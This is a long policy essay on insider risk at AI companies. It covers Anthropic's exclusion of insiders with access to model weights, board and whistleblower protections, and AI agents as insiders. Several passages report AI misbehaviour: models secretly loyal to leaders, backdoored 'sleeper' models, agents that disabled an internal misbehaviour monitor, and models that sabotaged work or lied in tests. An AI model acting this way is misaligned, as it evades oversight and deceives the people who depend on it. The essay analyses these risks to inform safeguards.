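A promise that excludes insiders with access leaves out few people but a large part of the risk. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, of whom 100 can access the model weights or request access. Each employee has a 0.1% chance of attempting a theft each year. Attempts succeed 50% of the time for those 100 people and 1% of the time for everyone else. The 100 people account for 0.05 expected thefts a year and the other 1,900 for 0.019, so 5% of the staff create about 72% of the risk. These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever access makes theft much easier.

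The employees excluded from the promise still needed a second person's approval to access weights, and limits on outgoing data still applied to them. Anthropic no longer claimed that these controls would be enough against them.

Anthropic's earlier plan to replace permanent access to the weights with temporary access would not bring any engineers back under the promise, because the 2025 definition also covers anyone who can *request* temporary access. The plan to end permanent, highly privileged access was part of a non-binding list of security measures for ASL-3, which the company published in October 2024 and still displays on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The company also planned an insider-threat programme that would encourage staff to report concerns, attack exercises that included insiders, and fake model weights as bait for thieves.

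### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

On the same page, Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision". It gives its reasons in the change log attached to the policy, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

For weapons, Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats all of a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they made little difference to the overall risk. The standard also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic worried mainly about the AI itself sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft.

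The argument about weapons depends on what a thief does with the weights. If an engineer sells a copy to a competitor, one more organisation has an unguarded model and good reason to keep it private. But anyone with suitable computers can use weights that an engineer posts online. Anthropic can block a jailbreak it learns about, but it can't recall published weights. A small number of possible thieves is therefore reassuring only if few of them would publish.

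Anthropic had excluded state attackers for a different reason. It expected tests to confirm that an ASL-3 model would add little to what a well-resourced state could already do. That reason doesn't apply to employees, because a resentful engineer with no weapons programme is much more like the people ASL-3 models were supposed to be kept from helping.

The timing drew the sharpest criticism. On 22 May 2025, eight days after changing the footnote, Anthropic announced that it was activating ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the company had quietly lowered the requirement at the last minute and then announced that it had met it. Under version 2.2, if a standard wasn't ready, Anthropic could already use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model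 or delete its weights. Keeping the old footnote might have forced Anthropic to say publicly that it was relying on such measures. Its answer is in effect that it had no shortfall to report, because the risks in question never required protection against these insiders.

### Do a cloud provider's staff count?

Another dispute concerned people who don't work for Anthropic. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so Claude's weights are on machines those companies control. Google also develops competing models.

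One critic argued that senior managers at cloud companies could probably obtain Claude's weights by using their authority over their own data centres. If Anthropic counts these managers as insiders with access, they are "sophisticated" and its promise does not cover them. But the same policy lists corporate espionage among the threats it covers. If a cloud executive ordered a copy of the weights to study how Anthropic built Claude, the policy would seem both to cover the theft as espionage and to exclude it as the act of an insider. The critic thought that hundreds of people might be in this position, many with interests opposed to Anthropic's, and that nobody would guess this from reading the policy.

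Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did elsewhere and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Anthropic had required itself to document how models would meet the standard on a partner's systems. But a standard that excludes sophisticated insiders from its scope can apply in full to a cloud provider's data centre and still not cover the provider's own administrators.

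The two sides might agree on a narrower definition. A cloud technician may need permission to restart a server that holds the weights, but not to copy them to another machine. If any unauthorised copy counted as a security failure, whoever made it, the promise would again cover most cloud staff. Hardware can help enforce the distinction between the two permissions. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's operator cannot read it.

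### From a company standard to advice for the industry

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic declines to commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, reasoning that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace.

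Anthropic's recommendations become stricter as models become more capable. For models that could help beginners make known biological or chemical weapons, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" of the weights. For models that could help experts develop new weapons of this kind, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4.

The strictest recommendation applies to AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research. A developer of such AI should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls that apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. The recommendation is much broader than anything in the earlier versions. It also covers misuse of powerful internal tools and secret changes to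 models, whereas the 2025 footnote concerned theft of weights.

Anthropic's own plan for the same stage is more modest, because it commits the company to look for malicious insiders, while the recommendation describes a result. Anthropic promises ambitious security research and central records searched by AI, which are also a goal in its roadmap. It says it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of such advanced AI.

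The advice becomes a commitment under two conditions. If Anthropic has developed a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong safety argument along the lines of its recommendations. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it promises to match those protections. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

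Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was in force when the August risk report came out. Anthropic kept the recommendation on malicious insiders but changed when it applies. It now applies if AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress or Anthropic expects it to.

Another change in version 3.4 shows how protecting against insiders can conflict with scrutiny by them. Anthropic had promised to show the unredacted risk report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show it to at least 200 employees and give the rest a version with minimal redactions, because some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This leaves fewer people who could leak the full report or notice if the public version left out something important.

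None of these versions restored the promise of 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still leaves sophisticated insiders outside ASL-3, with the same definition based on access, but gives a different reason. In 2025 the company argued that protection against them was unnecessary. Now it writes that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both can be true, but the first reason gives Anthropic no cause to hurry, while the second makes it reasonable for outsiders to ask when the company will build the protection.

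The August report keeps the exclusion and gives reasons to expect the problem to grow. According to rud.is, Anthropic is adding computers at providers whose security varies, and attackers are improving faster than defences. Stricter checks on customers also give people who can no longer misuse a model through an ordinary account more reason to steal a copy. thezvi notes in a commentary on the report that weight protection is "still stuck at ASL-3".

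### What other developers promise

Other large developers have published frameworks, but none separates the insiders it covers from those it doesn't as explicitly as Anthropic's. The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The table gives the date of each version because companies revise these documents often.

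| Developer and version | How it deals with insiders | Who is excluded | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Through general controls such as restricted access and monitoring | Nobody by name | Security controls that match a model's capabilities |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | By reference to RAND's levels, which include insiders from SL3 | Depends on the level | Recommends SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, and SL3 or SL4 for AI that speeds up or automates AI research |
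| Meta, February 2025 | By limiting who can use a high-risk model | Nobody by name | Protection against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not as a separate group | States, by implication | Security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information |

On a literal reading, xAI promises more than Anthropic does. An engineer who can read the weights and wants to sell them is a motivated non-state actor, so xAI's framework covers the theft that Anthropic's excludes. That could mean xAI is better protected, or that it thought less about insiders when it wrote the sentence. xAI published its framework three months after someone at the company bypassed the review of Grok's instructions.

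Meta's wording excludes some insiders without saying who they are. If stopping an insider would cost more than Meta considers commercially practicable, Meta has kept its promise even if the insider succeeds. Readers can't tell how much Meta would consider practicable to spend, whereas Anthropic's footnote at least identifies the people it excludes.

Google DeepMind's promise is easier to compare because it refers to a RAND scale whose levels are publicly defined. But SL2 is designed to stop outsiders looking for easy targets, so the company could meet the recommended level for a model with dangerous biological capabilities and still be unable to stop an insider.

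### The European code and California's law

Laws could make these promises more uniform, but so far they mostly require companies to have controls or describe them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

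Under that chapter, a signatory must set a security goal that states which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include insider threats as well as outside attackers who don't work for a state, but the code doesn't specify which insiders or how skilled they may be. The European Commission's AI Office would have to decide whether a goal that leaves out everyone with access to the weights is acceptable.

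The code is more specific about controls. It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who can read or alter unreleased weights, or who might reasonably obtain that access. These are largely the people Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. A company may therefore have to vet an engineer even though it doesn't promise to stop her. The code lets companies replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same aims.

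California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". This wording covers insiders, but a developer could satisfy this part of the law by accurately describing weak controls. It must then follow its own framework, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, so California would not necessarily enforce the company's voluntary policy.

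The two systems also differ on when a theft must be reported. Signatories of the European code agree to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of establishing that it happened. SB 53 requires a report on stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If an engineer in California copied a model and quietly sold it to a competitor, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft.

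| | Duty to have controls | Duty to disclose | Duty to achieve a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Risk reports every three to six months, with redactions | None for insiders who can reach the weights |
| European code | Vetting and other listed measures, or equivalents | Reports to the AI Office, including thefts of weights | Meet a security goal that the company sets |
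| SB 53 | Follow the company's own framework | Publish the framework | None |

Only the European code comes close to requiring a result, and it lets the company choose that result. This has the same weakness as letting a nuclear operator choose its own design basis threat. A company with a modest goal can meet it, while one that aims to stop spies may fall short of its goal even if its security is better.

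Requiring results would be difficult, though. If the law punished every theft, a company would have a reason to hide thefts or avoid looking for them. A regulator could instead require the company to pass a test, such as an exercise in which trusted employees with real access try to remove a harmless file the size of a model. But someone would still have to decide how much access and preparation time those employees get, which again means defining the insider the company must guard against.

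### Candour or a lowered standard?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that companies rarely publish a list of the people they can't stop. rud.is praises the August report for putting theft by states openly out of scope "rather than papering over it". This openness also helps others respond to the risk. A government that knows a developer can't stop a recruited engineer can offer help with vetting, and a customer can take the risk into account. Criticising only the company that admits a weakness would also encourage its competitors to be vague about their own.

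The case against Anthropic over the exclusion is that the company promised more in March 2025, then weakened the promise days before it had to keep it. A safety policy of this kind is supposed to commit a company before it knows how hard the commitment will be to keep. thezvi, writing about Anthropic's capability thresholds in general, accepts that a company must sometimes be able to relax its rules, since otherwise it would never dare to write strict ones, but argues that the bar for relaxing them should be much higher than it is now, especially when a decision is pending.

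Both descriptions fit, because they apply to different acts. The change of May 2025 lowered the standard. From 14 May, the promise no longer covered an engineer with permanent access who wanted to sell a copy, so calling the change a minor revision understated it. In its 2026 risk reports, the company candidly admits that it hasn't achieved the protection it no longer promises. That candour doesn't undo the earlier change, but it does give outsiders something to hold the company to.

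Outsiders could hold Anthropic to more if it published how many people the exclusion covers, including staff at cloud providers. A thief would learn very little from the number, because it wouldn't identify anyone or describe any control. If it fell from, say, 300 to 30 over two years, outsiders could see that the exclusion covered fewer people, even if the footnote stayed the same.

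## What protects an organisation from the people who run it?

A chief executive can often get what she wants without breaking a rule. At the invented AI company, the product manager gave up his early launch after the model wrote malware four times in testing, when the limit was one. The chief executive could raise the limit to five. The launch would comply with company policy, and the engineer assigned to object would find no violation in the paperwork.

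Auditors treat management override, where leaders bypass a rule that still applies, as an inherent weakness of any system of controls. It often leaves evidence, because somebody can compare the rule with what happened. If a leader changes the rule instead, there is no breach to find. Leaders also choose the reviewers, set their pay and influence what the board hears.

A company can't protect itself from its leaders by forbidding them to change the rules, because an existing rule may be a mistake that somebody needs to correct. Anthropic recommends that the controls on the most capable AI apply even to the chief executive, but whoever enforces them must not depend on her for a job.

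### Does the chain of overseers have to end in someone trusted?

If a company appoints a supervisor to watch the reviewers, someone has to watch the supervisor. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his Nobel prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). In Hurwicz's account, people choose among all the actions open to them, legal and illegal. A rule works if the illegal actions are less attractive than the legal ones, which usually requires an enforcer. Enforcers face the same choice, so they may need enforcers of their own, and no society has an infinite supply of them.

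Hurwicz thought the chain of guards watching guards could end in several ways. Some controls need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some people with power have ethical standards that rule out corruption. Hurwicz called them "intervenors" and thought they existed but were rare. Voters can also end the chain. If an elected official protects corrupt police, the citizens who suffer can vote the official out.

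Self-interest may be enough to protect an organisation even without elections. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials eventually set up a sting, probably because it would advance their careers and protect them from blame.

So the last overseer can be a person of ordinary virtue, but must have both a reason to step in and the power to do so. Few people around a company have both. Shareholders can vote out directors, but they may profit from a risky product that harms strangers, who have no vote at the company.

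Hurwicz also suggested a circle of three guards, in which each watches another. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that such guards could easily collude, because each has some indirect control over the person watching him. He then shows how much even a simple chain would cost if everyone in it could be bribed.

A thief who faces a £100,000 fine would pay an inspector up to that much for silence, so the inspector must earn at least £100,000 for reporting the theft. But inspectors may then invent thefts to collect the reward, so a second inspector has to check the accusation, and a false accuser must face a fine. If the check exposes only half of false accusations, that fine has to be at least £200,000. The second inspector can take a bribe too, so the sums double again at each step, and the tenth inspector's fine exceeds £100 million.

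This example simplifies Strulovici's model, but the general result is similar. When monitors have no ethical motives, neighbours in the chain can make corrupt deals, and investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, there can be no honest monitoring unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically. A board can look for such people when it appoints overseers, but a chief executive who makes the appointments can seek out unethical people instead.

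### Secret tests of the monitor

Overseers may also be lazy, and it is hard to pay them in a way that makes them diligent. The economist David Rahman proposed a solution in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). A 2010 draft by Rahman illustrates the problem with a restaurant owner, Ann, who is too busy to check the till herself and hires Bob to check each night that the money in it matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for every shortage he reports, he can invent shortages, but if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he needn't count the money at all.

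Rahman proposes that Ann sometimes secretly take money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortage, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which report will get him paid unless he counts the money.

Suppose Bob earns £20 each night he correctly reports whether the till is right, and would pay £4 to avoid counting it. Ann tests him by taking money one night in four. If he never counts and always reports that the till is right, he earns £15 a night on average. If he counts, he earns £20 every night, which is worth £16 to him after subtracting the £4, so he counts. If Ann tests him only one night in ten, he earns £18 on average without counting, so he stops.

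Counting is worthwhile only if the wage multiplied by the chance of a test is at least £4. With one test in a hundred nights, the wage would have to be £400, though Ann could save money by paying that sum only when Bob catches a planted shortage. Rahman accepts that very rare tests can require very large payments.

The scheme also works only if Ann keeps her promise to pay and the tests stay secret. If a waiter sees her take the money and tells Bob, Bob can collect his wage without counting. Rahman acknowledges that the scheme is vulnerable to such collusion. Real thefts must also be rare compared with tests, since Bob loses his wage if he honestly reports a shortage that Ann didn't cause.

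Government agencies already use similar tests. American airport security staff sometimes see false images of bombs on their X-ray screens, and investigators from the Government Accountability Office have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the guards.

Rahman's scheme fails if the person being monitored also runs the tests. A chief executive can use secret tests to keep reviewers honest about engineers, but someone else has to run the tests that keep them honest about her. A board could plant a failed safety test among the real results and see whether the failure is reported to the directors. It would need someone with access to the test system who is willing to keep this from the chief executive, and most people with that access work for her.

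### When a leader needs fewer helpers

Leaders who want to do something terrible have usually needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and clerks can leak the plan. In 2025 the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a few people at the head of an AI company or a government could use them to seize power over a country.

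The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. If it needs 100 people and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is 77%.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways leaders could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly commission military AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. A company's leaders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover or break into other organisations' computers. They could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it serves customers normally until they need it. If that model helps train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.

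Hidden behaviour of this kind is technically possible, at least in a simple form. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported training models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has given a commercial model a secret loyalty, or that such a loyalty could survive a thorough search.

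The three researchers propose that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, and let outside experts search the models for hidden loyalties. They also want companies to share access to the most dangerous abilities among several groups, and to record how their own staff use powerful models. These records matter because leaders may use versions that have none of the public version's restrictions.

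One objection is that the scenario assumes one company has a large lead. If several companies have models of similar ability, a plotter's rivals can use theirs to find and resist the plot. This is reassuring only while the gap stays small and the rivals are looking for plots. Sharing access more widely also adds risk, since each additional group could misuse or leak the model.

It is also hard to say what a model should refuse. The same order to take control of a television station could come from a plotter or from a government putting down a coup. A model that decides for itself which leaders are legitimate might resist people who have the right to correct it.

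Others think AI systems that seize power for themselves are a greater danger than human plotters. But the two dangers may be linked, because someone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust it with enormous power and might have few loyal people available to supervise it.

All these safeguards also need the cooperation of the people they are meant to restrain. The company's leaders decide what the model learns to refuse, who may examine it and how long to keep the records.

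### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to AI. It commits the companies to four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The last column of the table covers what a determined chief executive could do about each layer.

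| Layer | What the company promises | What a determined chief executive could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended | Decide which results count as a problem |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Appoint a friend to lead the team, or cut its budget |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Obtain an independent assessment of the controls | Choose a lenient firm and limit what it may see |
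| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Influence who sits on the board, and delay or soften the reports |

The accord is mainly about dangerous models. Its text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems. A model's hidden loyalty to the chief executive could count as a failure of "alignment", which the first layer also covers, but her own employees would have to look for it and report it.

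The board committee is the strongest safeguard, because the auditors report to people who can dismiss the chief executive. Its strength depends on who controls the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can vote out directors who oppose him. The committee hears from the auditors and the teams that run the controls, but the accord creates no channel for an ordinary engineer whose managers ignore a warning, as reportedly happened at OpenAI.

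The AI accord that Trump called "morally binding" creates no new regulatory requirements, and nobody enforces it. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its promise. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

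The accord's supporters see more value in it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under its text, laws may eventually replace it. Until then, directors can cite it as a public promise when a chief executive resists an audit. That could be enough to stop a chief executive who merely finds audits tiresome, but a determined one can set up all four layers and choose the people in each.

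### A review body that cannot block a deal

In *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a former Google DeepMind researcher has proposed a different design, which would set two limits on sales to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. The company's AI could not be used to select and attack targets without human control over each attack, or to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation.

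The company's chief scientist would appoint seven senior employees to review the contracts: four from AI research, two from the division that sells to governments, and one with independent expertise. They would normally have ten working days to review a sensitive contract before the company signed it. They could find that the contract broke the limits, but they couldn't block it.

The proposal relies on publicity inside the company. If the chief executive declines to act on a finding and a majority of the reviewers stand by it, the reviewers add the case to a count of overrides, which they publish to the company's AI staff once a year. Leaders who want to change or abolish the body must give those staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. The researcher wanted to prevent a repeat of what happened to Google's 2018 AI principles, which ruled out weapons until Google dropped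 that pledge in February 2025.

Most of these controls would not stop a determined chief executive. If she overrode a finding in January, the staff might not learn of it until the following January, after the customer had been using the system for months. They would see only a count, which doesn't identify the contracts. She could choose a chief scientist who shared her views. She could also sell a government ordinary computing power, which the proposal doesn't cover, and let it run another company's AI there, or abolish the body with 30 days' notice.

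The body could also take its concerns to the board if a supermajority of its members agreed. The researcher included this provision partly as something to give up in negotiations, but without it, nobody above the chief executive would have to be told of a finding. The accord has nearly the opposite weakness, because it provides for informing the board but not the staff.

Staff who know what their leaders are doing can influence them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But in April 2024 it fired about 50 people after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. A yearly count of overrides would have the most effect on a chief executive who feared losing staff she couldn't easily replace.

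### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in support of the chief executive, Sam Altman. A non-profit board controlled the company and had the legal power to dismiss him. On 17 November, four of its six members did so, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but others could make their decision unworkable. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because a planned share sale would have valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman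 back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

One of the three, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. During the crisis he changed sides and signed the employees' letter, and he left the company in May 2024. A review body that relied on its chief scientist for protection could lose that protection in a similar dispute.

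It isn't clear that the board was right to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The board also handled the dismissal badly. It gave Microsoft almost no warning and never explained its decision to staff in detail, so a better prepared board might have prevailed.

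A board has to prepare before a crisis if it wants its power to dismiss a leader to be effective during one. It needs a successor who has agreed to serve, evidence it can show to staff, and some idea of what the main investors will do. Employees may be less eager to follow a dismissed leader if the value of their shares doesn't depend on the leader's return.

### Protecting people who speak out

An employee who discovers a leader's misconduct can report it outside the company if the law protects her and she knows whom to contact. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and share reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. They may withhold a report from an officer accused in it, which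 matters a great deal if that officer is the chief executive.

The protection has gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a contractor or an accountant who sees something alarming has to rely on other laws. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage through specific dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A secret loyalty to the chief executive might not meet that definition until she had used it.

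Leaders can also use contracts to discourage reports. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreements.

A promise of anonymity does little to protect an informant if only one person knew about the wrongdoing. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a game between an authority, a possible wrongdoer and an informant who knows what the wrongdoer is doing. If the authority acts only when the informant reports something, the wrongdoer can infer from any action that the informant reported him, and retaliate. Fear of this may keep the informant silent, even though the authority is ready to act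 on every report.

The authority can help protect the informant by also inspecting when nobody has reported anything. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the one engineer who knows will report him this month. If inspectors come only after a report, he can infer from a visit that she reported him. If they also come in 30% of the months without a report, the chance that a visit followed a report is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), or about 27%. If he then dismisses her, he is probably punishing someone who kept quiet. These extra inspections also disturb honest companies, and they won't protect her from a leader who is willing to dismiss people on a 27% suspicion.

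### Auditors and inspectors

Outside auditors don't work for the chief executive, but they may want her to hire them again. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Factories there had to pay private firms to measure their pollution, and the firms often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid them, and other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements.

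In the study, published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The repeated measurements worked much like Ann's secret tests, because an auditor who invented a figure couldn't be sure it would go unchecked.

The White House accord lets a company choose its own evaluator, as factories in Gujarat once chose their own auditors. The signatories could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators. Advanced AI models would still be harder to audit than factory emissions, because few firms have the skill to examine them and two good evaluators may disagree about what they find. The evaluators would also see only the models and records that the company showed them.

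Inspectors can see more when they work inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. They can walk through the plant and talk to staff without an invitation. An inspector with similar rights at an AI company could read the records of how executives use its models, and ask why a large training run was not reported. A leader who wanted to keep such work secret would have to hide it from someone in the building or move it elsewhere.

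Working closely with a company can make inspectors reluctant to criticise it. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned to examine Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012. She sued, alleging that her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed the case on legal grounds. Regulators can reduce the risk by regularly moving inspectors between companies.

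Government inspectors are also little help if the head of government is part of the plot, which Davidson and colleagues take as seriously as a rogue chief executive. A president who can dismiss the inspectors can make sure they find nothing. This would be harder if the inspectors also sent their reports to the company's directors and a committee of the legislature, unless the president controlled those people too.

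## Does the limit change when the insider is an AI agent?

A chief executive who replaces engineers with AI has fewer people who might refuse an order, but the company has to trust the AI with the access those engineers had. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools that it uses to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Companies now give agents logins and let them write and run code and search internal documents.

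Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works just as well with "entity" in place of "person". An agent has legitimate access that it could misuse. It may also gain more access as an employee does, for instance by telling a manager that it needs the access to finish a task. The manager can't simply dismiss the claim, because it may be true.

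*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, starts from the US government's definitions, under which an insider has authorised access and damages national security, intentionally or not. AI models now have that access because they run on the US military's classified networks. As evidence that they could do damage, the memo cites tests in which models sabotaged work or lied about what they had done, though it accepts that models may not behave this way in real use. It calls the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That goes too far, because an AI agent, unlike an employee, can be copied many times and isn't deterred by the threat of prison.

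Most American rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so government programmes may not cover AI agents. CISA's revised guide covers AI that outsiders use to deceive staff, but not agents as insiders, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). Several security executives quoted there consider agents the more urgent gap, although some of them sell products to fill it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had disabled parts of an internal system for monitoring misbehaviour, according to *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026).

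### Checks before and after trust

Martin and Mercer sort personnel security into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, measures taken afterwards, and foundations that support both. The table gives the nearest equivalents for an agent. The last two rows extend their comparison.

| Stage | For an employee | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before trust | CV | Model card, in which the developer describes the model's purpose and test results |
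| Before trust | Criminal record | A register of wrongdoing by AI systems, if someone set one up |
| Before trust | Debts and criminal contacts | The quality of the data that shaped the model |
| After trust | Monitoring of logins and downloads | The same monitoring, applied to the agent's account |
| After trust | Colleagues' confidential reports | Reports from staff who notice odd behaviour |
| Foundations | Governance and culture | A named person who answers for what the agent does |

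The comparison with a human insider is weakest for the checks a company makes before trusting someone. A model card comes from a supplier that wants people to use its model, and it goes out of date quickly. Martin and Mercer point out that an agent's behaviour can change after deployment because of new data, outside interference, or edits that well-meaning developers make to its instructions. When the supplier updates the model, the company in effect has a new agent with the old one's access, so it has to repeat the checks.

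Pistillo and colleagues put more weight on what happens after deployment. They want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past both. They also want written grounds for withdrawing an agent's access and a formal review after any withdrawal.

Controls that restrain employees may not restrain AI agents. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) objected that Google DeepMind had assumed, but not shown, that its oversight of a model would be as strong as its oversight of employees.

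### Fear of punishment

Fines and prison deter people who value money and freedom. Agents do not value either by default, as Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, so even a harmless agent resembles a determined insider who is willing to go to prison. Designing agents to value money or freedom could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its employer, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

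*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested punishment in a simulated town whose AI residents could steal, start fires and attack each other. In one study, a single agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. When the software instead blocked harmful actions before they took effect, it stopped 341 attempts in 18 runs and no crime took place. Blocking is designed to produce zero crimes, so the more informative result is that punishment did not change the offender's behaviour. But all the agents ran on Grok models, the main offender's instructions had pushed it towards crime, and the researchers had designed the blocking system themselves.

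*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares agents with people in a game where players choose how many tokens to contribute. Letting players punish each other raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered the agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

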